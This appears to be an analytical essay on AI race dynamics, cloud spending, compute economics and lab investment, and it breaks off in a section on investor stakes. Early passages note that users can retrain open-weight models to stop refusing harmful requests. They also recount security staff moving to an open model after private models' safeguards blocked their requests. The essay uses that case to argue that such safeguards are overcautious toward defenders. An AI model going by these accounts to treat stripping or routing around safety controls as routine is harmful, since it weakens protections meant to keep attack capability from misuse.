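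A model can be cheap without being open. OpenAI keeps the weights of its cheap GPT-6 Luna private, so it can screen requests, cut off a customer who misuses the model and fix a flaw for everyone at once. Microsoft can do the same with its MAI models when it runs them.

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't do any of this for copies on other people's machines, and it can't take those copies back. Users can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A developer can build some protections into the weights, as Moonshot did by removing security material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. But the model kept most of its hacking ability, and a determined user could try to teach it what was missing.

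Supporters of wider access can point to an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The company's security staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading private models. Silicon Canals reports that the providers' safety controls blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines. Nadella used the incident to argue that businesses need more than one model. It also shows that safeguards can hinder defenders when they most need help, without affecting attackers who already have an open model.

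But a model that will analyze working attack code for Hugging Face will do the same for the person who wrote it. Whether open models help defenders more than attackers depends partly on whether defenders could get the same help elsewhere. Labs can give approved security teams access with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did when it first offered its Mythos model only to selected customers. That keeps most attackers out, but it helps only teams approved before an attack begins, and small companies are less likely to have approval.

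Low prices matter for safety too, even when the weights stay private. Cheap models are most useful when the user can try many times and easily tell which attempt worked. Many computer attacks meet these conditions, because an attacker knows right away when a break-in succeeds. Defenders can also use cheap models to search their own software for flaws, but they then have to check that each repair works and breaks nothing else, which can take far longer than finding the flaw.

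## Does a company that expects commodity models still have a reason to race?

Much of the fear about AI races comes from the idea that the first company to build a very powerful system will win everything, which would give every company reason to hurry and neglect safety. An executive who expects several developers to share the market, as Nadella does, doesn't have that reason. But companies also compete hard for shares of ordinary markets, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft plan to spend a combined total of almost $600 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets, mostly data centers and chips.

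### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works rather than causing a disaster.

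A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Here e stands for "enmity," or how much the team minds losing. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. A team that does slightly less safety work is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it does. The two effects balance when every team chooses the safety level

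s = μ/(en)

Here n is the number of teams and μ is the highest possible skill. If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. With three teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one third, and the chance of disaster is 67 percent. If e falls to one half, the chance falls to 33 percent. If e falls to one third, every team chooses full safety.

A company that expects to share the market is like a team with low enmity, because it can still make money when a rival succeeds. So far, the model supports the hope that companies will race less dangerously if they expect AI models to become commodities.

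Other results depend on the race having only one winner. In the model, only the winner's safety level matters, because the losers never build anything. In a shared market, customers use several developers' systems at once, and any of them could cause a disaster. If three systems each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 27 percent.

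Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other. In the example with three teams and e = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67 to 75 percent if every team knows the others' skill, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. That pressure should be weaker in a shared market, where a company that falls slightly behind loses only a few customers.

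### Competing for shares of a market

Economists use the word contest for a competition in which everyone pays to take part, whether or not they win. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, surveys the subject. In the simplest version, a company's chance of winning is its share of everyone's spending. If the prize is V, the company spends x and its rivals together spend X, its expected profit is

V × x/(x + X) − x

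An extra dollar of spending raises the company's expected winnings by V × X/(x + X)², so the company keeps spending until that amount falls to a dollar. With n equal companies, X is (n − 1)x, and each spends

x = V(n − 1)/n²

Suppose three companies compete for a prize of $900 billion. Each spends $200 billion and wins $300 billion on average, so each expects a profit of $100 billion.

Now suppose the companies split the $900 billion in proportion to what they spent. The fraction x/(x + X) is now a company's share of the market instead of its chance of winning, but its expected profit is the same, so it still spends $200 billion. Expecting a shared market therefore doesn't necessarily reduce spending.

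All three companies would do better if they spent less. If each spent $20 billion, they would split the market the same way and each keep $280 billion. But any one of them could then raise its spending to about $150 billion and take 79 percent of the market.

Adding competitors doesn't solve the problem either. Total spending rises from $600 billion with three companies to $810 billion with ten, even though each of the ten spends only $81 billion.

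### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that companies are equally efficient, choose their spending at the same time and care only about their average profit. A company that dislikes risk would prefer a certain $300 billion to a one-in-three chance of $900 billion.

It also assumes that the prize is fixed. Corchón shows that contestants spend more if their efforts make the prize bigger, and cloud executives think theirs will. Nadella told Patel that moving Microsoft's Office customers to the cloud had "expanded the market like crazy," and that he expected AI to do the same.

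Finally, the formula assumes that companies can't recover any of the money they spend. But a data center keeps some value, because its owner can rent it to someone else. If companies could recover half of what they spent, each company in the example would spend $400 billion and still have $200 billion at risk.

The formula doesn't distinguish between spending on better models and spending on more computing capacity, which matters a great deal if models are becoming commodities. In a more general version of the formula, an exponent sets how strongly relative spending affects the result. If the exponent is one half, each company spends $100 billion instead of $200 billion, and if it is zero, each spends nothing.

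When customers can't tell models apart, a better model wins few of them, so the exponent for spending on capability should be low. The profits from selling models should be small too. But a cloud company can't sell computing that it doesn't have, and cheaper models may increase the demand for computing. A company that expects commodity models therefore has less reason to join a capability race but may have more reason to join a capacity race. (The two are hard to keep apart if new data centers also make models more capable.)

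### What a small lead is worth

The $200 billion result compares a shared market with a lottery in which the biggest spender can still lose, but it doesn't cover a contest that the best performer always wins. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) tested all three kinds on 144 students, who competed in pairs for small cash prizes. Each student chose an effort from 0 to 100, and the computer multiplied it by a random number to get the student's performance.

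When luck played a smaller part, theory predicted an effort of 71 if the best performer won everything, and 35 in both the lottery and the shared contest. The students chose averages of 62, 51 and 45, respectively. So sharing the prize reduced effort, but the students worked harder for a share than theory predicted.

A best-performer contest draws more effort because a tiny lead can be worth the whole prize. Suppose three companies are each spending $200 billion and one spends another $10 billion. In a shared market, its share rises from 33.3 to 34.4 percent and its revenue rises by $9.8 billion, slightly less than the extra spending. If the biggest spender takes everything, the same $10 billion raises its expected revenue by $600 billion.

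The same arithmetic applies to safety. Suppose a company could get the same advantage for free by skipping some safety tests, but would risk an accident that wiped out all its revenue. Skipping the tests pays in the shared market only if the chance of an accident is below about 3 percent, but in the winner-take-all market it pays even if the chance is as high as 67 percent. Both figures exclude harm to others, so even a company in a shared market may take risks that the public would not accept.

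The more time a company saves by neglecting safety, the more it gains. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a model in which teams divide a market in proportion to how fast they develop their products, and unsafe teams develop faster. If two of three teams are careful and the third gains 50 percent in speed by being careless, the third team's share rises from 33 to 43 percent. The model also includes a chance that customers find out, in which case the careless team earns nothing. With these numbers, being careless raises the team's expected share unless the chance of being found out is above 22 percent.

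*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a game with a much larger reward for getting ahead. Two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. If one is always unsafe and the other always safe, the unsafe player earns 121.6 points unless a disaster takes them all, and the safe player earns 5.4. If players must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe, both will be unsafe whenever the chance of disaster is below about 51 percent.

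### When everyone shares the danger

A company may hold back if an accident at any lab would ruin them all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs in this position. Each lab decides how much of its computing to devote to making its models more capable in the period before AI surpasses human experts in every field. Moving faster leaves less time for safety research but improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. One parameter controls how much arriving early improves those odds.

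In the baseline, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A less decisive contest resembles a market where customers can switch to a later model, which is close to what Nadella expects.

| Contest | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as decisive | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
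| Half as decisive | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Making the contest half as decisive slows the labs a great deal, but the chance of catastrophe is still eight times as high as under a common rule. Even when speed doesn't affect the prize, the labs go faster than they would under the rule, because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates.

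These numbers describe a scenario and aren't predictions. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the baseline contest setting so that the labs would spend half their computing on research. The model therefore can't show that a commercial prize is what drives real labs. It also leaves out the money labs earn from customers during the race.

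Nadella said that a lab's best model may be "one copy away" from becoming a commodity. In an extreme version of this in the race model, every lab publishes its findings immediately, so no lab can get ahead and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. Real copying takes longer. Open-weight models trail the best private ones by about three months, and in the race model's baseline, a lead that long still raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 25 percent.

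*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race with no final prize. Two firms earn profits continuously, and each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

Both firms may prefer to slow down together. Suppose their profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Both then earn more by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever if racing carries a risk equivalent to a constant hazard of more than 5 percent a year.

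Even if both firms prefer joint restraint, they may not achieve it, because each may still gain by racing while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, and at high risk racing is no longer stable. Firms that share a market can therefore race indefinitely if they think the danger is small.

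The paper also reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Armstrong and colleagues about information on rivals. In its model, firms find it harder to hold back if they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a lead before its rival reacts. In the 2013 model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond later, so knowing more about a rival can only change how much risk they take at the start. Labs watch each other and change course all the time, so the newer model seems closer to reality on this point.

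### What the companies are spending

Expecting commodity models has not made the cloud companies spend less. The table shows their capital expenditure in billions of dollars. The figures come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), except for Microsoft's latest quarter, which comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | July to September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
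|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| These three together | 175.3 | 515 or more | 585–595 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |

News reports often add Meta to the total, which brings planned spending for 2026 to between $720 billion and $740 billion. But Meta builds data centers mainly for its own apps and its Muse models, so its spending is weak evidence of how companies that host other developers' models behave. Amazon's figure also includes spending outside its cloud business, which accounted for only about 65 percent of the company's third-quarter spending. These totals exclude Oracle.

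The companies expect to spend more in 2027. Amazon said "meaningfully more" and Google said its spending would "increase significantly." Fitzgerald thinks the four companies, including Meta, will probably spend a trillion dollars that year.

Some of them are already spending more cash than they take in. Free cash flow is what a company has left after paying its running costs and capital expenditure. Amazon's was negative $42.4 billion over the year to September, compared with positive $14.8 billion a year earlier. Google's was negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter, though a European fine and the cost of building up inventory for its chip business reduced it.

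At the end of September, Google also had $924 billion in future purchase commitments for equipment, energy and other supplies, and another $152 billion in obligations such as leases that had not yet begun. Commitments like these make it harder for a company to slow down, even if its executives change their minds about AI.

Amazon and Google are each spending about $200 billion in a single year, but that does not make the $200 billion in the worked example a successful prediction. The example's $900 billion prize is invented, and the formula gives spending for a whole contest rather than one year.

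High spending doesn't prove that the companies are racing, because a company with no rivals would also build more data centers if it kept running out of capacity. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled in the year to the third quarter and Azure's grew by 48 percent, and Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said that "we still have demand that exceeds supply."

But some of the spending is meant to meet demand beyond current orders. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that its cloud could bring in a trillion dollars a year within five to ten years. He admitted that it might be more convenient to spread the cost over 25 years, but said "that's not the world that we live in." Investors were less sure, and Amazon's shares fell by about 7 percent after it reported its results. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by almost 13 percent after its results, although weak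 growth in Google's search business also worried investors.

### Microsoft's pause

Microsoft did hold back once, in the second half of 2024, when it gave up many of the data center sites it had planned to lease. It had started early, leasing sites and securing electricity in 2023, and according to Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis it had been on course to overtake Amazon as the largest provider of computing infrastructure by 2028. After the pause, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of Microsoft's 2028 data center capacity from 12–13 gigawatts to about 9.5.

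Nadella told Patel that Microsoft "didn't want to just be a hoster for one company," meaning OpenAI. He expected any customer that large to build its own data centers eventually, which would leave Microsoft with buildings it had designed for someone else. He also didn't want to buy too many chips of one generation, since Nvidia was releasing new ones faster. And he wanted capacity in more countries, because rules such as Europe's limit where a cloud company can process customers' data.

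Nadella's expectation that customers would use many different models was part of the reason. A data center built around one model's design could lose much of its value if a breakthrough changed how developers build models. He preferred to build for many models and many customers, who would also buy databases and storage, and he expected much of the profit to come from those.

The pause probably slowed the overall buildout much less than it slowed Microsoft. Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle took over sites Microsoft had given up. Dylan Patel said Oracle, then a fifth of Microsoft's size in data centers, would be bigger than Microsoft by the end of 2027. He estimated that Oracle was earning a 35 percent gross margin on the business Microsoft had turned down.

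The contest formula gives a similar result. Suppose one of the three companies cuts its spending from $200 billion to $100 billion and sticks to it. The other two gain by raising theirs to about $217 billion each, so total spending falls by only $66 billion, about two thirds of the cut. The company that holds back alone also loses market share. In Microsoft's case, rivals may have replaced a larger share of the cut, since they took over some of the same sites.

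Microsoft's pause was short. By November 2025 Nadella said the company was starting many more projects, and it was also renting capacity from Oracle and from neoclouds such as Nebius and Lambda. In October 2026 it lowered its spending plan for the year by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Nadella's reasons for the pause were commercial, and he did not present it as a way to slow AI development.

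### The hosts' own frontier models

If cloud companies were sure that models were becoming commodities, they would have little reason to develop expensive ones. Google isn't acting as if it were sure, since it develops Gemini and keeps it off AWS and Azure.

Microsoft is harder to classify. Nadella said in November 2025 that it would build a "world-class superintelligence team," where superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. He named researchers Microsoft had hired, including Amar Subramanya, who had worked on Gemini 2.5, and said the team would prepare for the five to eight breakthroughs he thought were still needed.

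Microsoft's models were well behind at the time. Its first text model entered at about 13th place on a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two answers, and two months later it had fallen to 36th. Microsoft had trained it on only about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a small fraction of what OpenAI later used for GPT-6 Astra.

Nadella said the small scale was deliberate. Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's models, and he didn't want to use computing power to duplicate them. Relying on OpenAI may reduce Microsoft's own part in the capability race, but OpenAI is racing partly on Microsoft's behalf. The models Microsoft released in 2026 also seem aimed more at saving money than at reaching the frontier first.

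But he told Patel that a company like Microsoft should treat computing for research as a fixed cost of staying in business, and suggested that this computing might grow tenfold every 16 months or two years. Only the rest of the spending should follow customer demand. An executive who expects models to become commodities may therefore still plan for research computing to grow very quickly.

One explanation is that he might be wrong, and a single developer might win everything. Suppose a company gives this a 10 percent chance, and the winner would take $900 billion. The expected prize is then $90 billion, and by the contest formula each of three companies would spend $20 billion trying to win it. That is a tenth of what each would spend if a single winner were certain, but still enough to pay for a serious research program. Each company would spend this in addition to whatever it spent to win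 a share of the ordinary market.

Amazon's program looks more modest. Its open-weight model Ergo, about six months behind the best private model, is good enough to make models cheaper for Amazon's cloud customers, but not to win a capability race. Amazon also talks to investors more about serving customers than about reaching the frontier. Fitzgerald counts how often executives mention superintelligence when they report results, and found no mentions from Amazon in October. This is weak evidence because the count for Google was also zero.

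Microsoft's position may change as 2032 approaches and its rights to OpenAI's models run out. Dylan Patel asked how anyone could be confident that Microsoft would have a leading lab of its own by then. Nadella answered that Microsoft would keep building its team and might also use other companies' frontier models in its products, as GitHub Copilot already did with Anthropic's.

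## Does the data-center buildout speed up frontier AI?

Even if a cloud company builds a data center to serve banks and hospitals rather than to advance AI, frontier labs can rent the same chips. The effect on AI progress depends on what labs do with the extra computing power and whether they could have found it elsewhere. A rough estimate is that a year of building brings frontier AI forward by one to seven months. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about what the labs would have done without the new data centers.

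### How computing power turns into better models

The most direct use of more chips is a larger training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. Labs have achieved this growth by using more chips at once, switching to better chips and training for longer.

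Training time can't grow for much longer. It has risen 1.4-fold a year, but runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects frontier labs to reach that limit around 2027. Once runs stop getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold unless labs added chips faster, so they will probably depend more on new data centers.

Microsoft is planning for growth close to this rate. Scott Guthrie aims to increase training capacity tenfold every 18 to 24 months, or 3.2 to 4.6 times a year. He told Patel that the Fairwater 2 site was effectively a tenfold increase over what OpenAI used to train GPT-5.

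Labs also need compute for experiments, because researchers usually test an idea on smaller models before using it in an expensive training run. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to these experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says other labs show the same pattern. With more chips, a lab can test more ideas and use the ones that work to improve later models.

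Inference can improve models too. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, use extra compute on each request. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason this way. Labs also run models to produce training data and to help with research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute that runs AI systems doing research and the compute for their experiments as separate inputs, so a shortage of either could hold up the work.

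GPU rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026 despite the data-center buildout, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which gives OpenAI's and Anthropic's own demand as the most likely cause. Rental prices rose even though a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023.

Finally, clouds help labs earn money for the next model. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. Cloud marketplaces bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic spends most of its new revenue on more compute. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute bill by about $4.3 billion, based on Sean's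 figures.

But customers also use compute that researchers want. Research took more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and about half in 2025. If research's share fell from two thirds to a half while total compute quadrupled, research compute would have tripled, and the rest of the growth would have gone to serving users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a somewhat higher figure for the capacity to run AI agents, but still well below tenfold. A lab facing this shortage has to choose between using compute to serve paying customers and using it to develop its next model.

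### How much compute do the labs have?

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has published its computing capacity over time, which it measured in electrical power. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into equivalent numbers of Nvidia H100 chips and estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in two years. The conversion uses chip specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI was renting.

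For the other labs, Epoch AI combines financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centers. The results are much less certain, especially for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies also use AI chips for other things.

| Lab | Compute in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
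| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were running worldwide. The worldwide total assumes chips take three months to go from sale to use. If they take six months, only 12 million were running and the five labs had about half.

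If all five labs split their compute as OpenAI did, developing frontier models took only about a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to running chatbots and coding assistants, choosing what people saw on Instagram, serving open-weight models and doing other work for cloud customers. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which includes serving Gemini to companies.

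AI labs' compute is growing faster than the world's total. In 2025, OpenAI's compute quadrupled while the world's tripled. Josh You finds in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending is growing faster than OpenAI's, which roughly triples each year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

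### More chips or better ideas?

If AI improved mainly because researchers found better methods, extra data centers would matter less. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, and fitted the equation

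ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the fraction of questions the model got right and c is the compute used to train it. The term δ captures methods the whole field learned over time, ν captures each developer's own methods, and ε covers everything else about the model. They found ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the left side, which would raise a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent.

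Compute explained most of the performance of frontier models. It accounted for 77 percent of the performance of Meta's Llama 2, the best model in the first year of the data, and 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last period. The top model's training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between the two, while shared improvements in method were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

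Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score fell 50-fold. That fits the split between routine and frontier work in the market for models, because better methods let many developers make adequate models with much less compute, while the best models still take enormous amounts. The buildout therefore probably does more to speed up the capability race than to lower the price of routine work.

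These results depend largely on one test, though a similar analysis of a mathematics test also found that compute was the dominant factor at the frontier. The data end soon after reasoning models appeared. The equation also counts only the compute used in each model's training run, not the compute used in the experiments that produced the developer's methods, so some of the effect attributed to ideas may be due to compute the developer used earlier.

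Methods play a larger role in other estimates. Epoch AI says nearly all the evidence suggests that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. But it warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data, and that new algorithms contribute less than researchers used to think.

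Better methods may themselves require more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested many well-known improvements and found that most gave small gains that were the same at every scale. Together, these gains made up only about 10 percent of the total efficiency gain at 2023 levels of compute. Much of the rest came from changes that help more in larger training runs, so a lab without enough chips for a large run would miss much of the benefit.

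It's also unclear whether more researchers, human or artificial, could make up for a shortage of chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) studied this with data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024. In its baseline model, research labor can easily replace compute, but it hardly can in an alternative model that accounts for experiments growing along with frontier models. If the alternative is right, chips will limit progress even when AI does most of the research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and assumes that experimental compute alone determines how fast methods improve, partly to keep the model simple.

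### What the labs have promised to buy

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic's future spending commitments, mostly for compute, were $895.4 billion in early November 2026 and $900.9 billion a week later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About half of the $900.9 billion falls before the end of 2030.

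Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $276.2 billion of these commitments, about 31 percent of the total. At least $110 billion of that is for Amazon over ten years. The 31 percent share understates Anthropic's dependence on the three companies. Sean notes that the total leaves out another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's TPU capacity planned for 2028 to 2031. Google also guarantees some of the income of Anthropic's other suppliers.

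In a statement posted by its investor GIC, Anthropic said it had signed agreements for up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip company Broadcom. According to an internal OpenAI memo cited by Epoch AI, Anthropic's total capacity was 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so these two agreements could add about seven times that much.

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle total $650 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. OpenAI expects its capacity to pass ten gigawatts in 2027.

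Anthropic is trying to become less dependent on its rivals. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company has spent years building software that spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. It has also started a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases the capacity for five years at a cost of $125.2 billion.

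### Could the labs have found the capacity elsewhere?

If only one cloud company held back, the labs would probably lose very little. Rivals took over several of the sites that Microsoft gave up in 2024. The same can happen with chips. Chipmakers can produce only so many each quarter, so a chip that Microsoft doesn't buy can go to Oracle or a neocloud, where a lab can rent it.

Because the supply of chips is limited, building data centers for ordinary customers may slow frontier AI in the short run. A chip that runs a bank's chatbot isn't available to a lab. Over several years the effect probably reverses, because large and steady orders give chipmakers and power companies a reason to expand. Quarterly sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

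Labs could also take over capacity that now serves ordinary customers, though not all of it is suitable for large training runs. These need huge numbers of chips with very fast connections between them; Nadella said Fairwater 2 has about five million network connections. A cloud's ordinary AI servers are spread over many smaller sites, often to be near customers. A lab could still use them for experiments or to produce training data, or move its own customers' requests there to free its best-connected chips for training.

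It is harder to say what would have happened if all the big cloud companies had built less, but Anthropic could hardly have built its own data centers. In 2023 it spent more than ten times its revenue of $41 million on compute, so it relied on investors, including Amazon and Google, for most of that money.

By 2026 lenders were much more willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt that funds Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged that year. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems that Anthropic will lease. They lent another $15.2 billion for five data centers that the neocloud Fluidstack will rent on Anthropic's behalf.

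Most of that money still relied on a larger company's credit. If Anthropic stops paying for the TPU systems, Broadcom has to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit. Google made a similar promise about Fluidstack's rent. The lenders charged 5.75 percent on most of the debt that Broadcom backs and 8.5 percent on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't, partly because the unbacked debt is also repaid last. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. I think that's right for 2026, but the case also shows how much the labs gain from the financial backing of suppliers like Google.

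Companies can't buy new capacity immediately, because a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build. A site with a working power connection is worth far more than undeveloped land. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring in. It plans for a low-growth scenario, around the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can pay its bills if demand is lower than expected.

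A lab that plans so cautiously will run short of compute if business goes well, and then it can only rent what others have already built. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute bill included $5 billion for short-term capacity at prices well above those in multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). Earlier in the year, it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The Colossus deal shows that labs can find such capacity outside the largest clouds.

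### An estimate in months

Suppose a lab's compute quadruples in a year, as OpenAI's did in both 2024 and 2025. If it starts with 1 unit, it gains 3. Let f be the share of that gain it would have obtained even if the large cloud companies had stopped expanding. Without their buildout it would have ended the year with 1 + 3f units instead of 4. The time it gained is therefore

months = 12 × ln(4/(1 + 3f)) / ln(g)

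where g is how much compute normally grows in a year of progress. Epoch AI's figure for training compute is 5. If f is one half, the lab would have had 2.5 units instead of 4, which is a 1.6-fold difference. At fivefold growth a year, it takes about 3.5 months to make that up.

This version assumes that all progress comes from compute. If better methods would arrive anyway and are worth another threefold increase in compute each year, a normal year of progress is worth a 15-fold increase, and the same shortfall delays progress by only 2.1 months.

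| Share of the gain the lab would have obtained anyway | Compute without the buildout | Months gained if progress comes only from compute | Months gained if methods also improve threefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 3.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50 percent | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 20 percent | 1.6 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

If compute explains 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance, as Mertens and colleagues found, the middle row would be about 3 months. If methods improve mainly through large experiments, losing compute would slow that improvement too, and the higher figures would be closer to the truth. Epoch AI's uncertainty about the growth of training compute matters less. Assuming fourfold growth instead of fivefold raises the 3.5 months to 4.1, and assuming sixfold growth lowers it to 3.1.

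The values of f are guesses. If a single cloud company held back, f seems likely to be 80 percent or more, given how quickly others replaced Microsoft. If all four hyperscalers held back together, I would guess 50 percent or less, since neoclouds and lenders could replace some of the capacity but would need more than a year. That figure was probably even lower in 2023, when labs had little revenue to borrow against.

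Three and a half months is slightly longer than the 93 days by which Raschka found the best open-weight model trailing the best private one. The effect would also add up. If the clouds' buildout raised a lab's growth from 2.5-fold to fourfold every year for three years, the lab would end up more than ten months ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

The calculation leaves out the revenue labs earn through cloud marketplaces, and including it would raise the estimate. It also covers only one lab. The buildout supplies several, and each may hurry more because its rivals also have more compute.

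Labs will also find it harder to get compute elsewhere as they use more of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of that supply at the end of 2025. In one of its illustrations, they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. By then there would be few other customers to outbid, and the labs' compute could grow only about as fast as the world's supply. To keep quadrupling their compute, they would need the industry's capital expenditure, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

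## Does backing several labs weaken an investor's influence over safety?

Cloud companies own stakes in labs that rent computers from them. Such an investor could in principle make a lab more careful, for instance by insisting on more testing before a release. In 2023 OpenAI had one major backer, Microsoft. Now the largest investors back more than one lab, and the leading labs have more than one large backer.

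Owning part of a second lab can strengthen an investor's influence over the first, because the investor has less to lose from a dispute. But a lab that has a second backer can more easily refuse the investor's demands.

### Who owns what

Microsoft had invested about $13.75 billion in OpenAI by October 2024, according to press reports collected in the US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The commission, which enforces competition law, had ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships and hand over internal documents. By October 2025, OpenAI's share sales to other investors had reduced Microsoft's stake from 32.5 percent to about 27 percent. OpenAI raised more money in 2026, with Microsoft among the investors, so the stake has probably changed again.

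Verdict reports that Amazon promised to invest $50 billion in that round, paying $15 billion first and the other $35 billion if OpenAI met certain conditions. At the $852 billion valuation that The Next Web gives for the round, $50 billion would buy about 6 percent of OpenAI.

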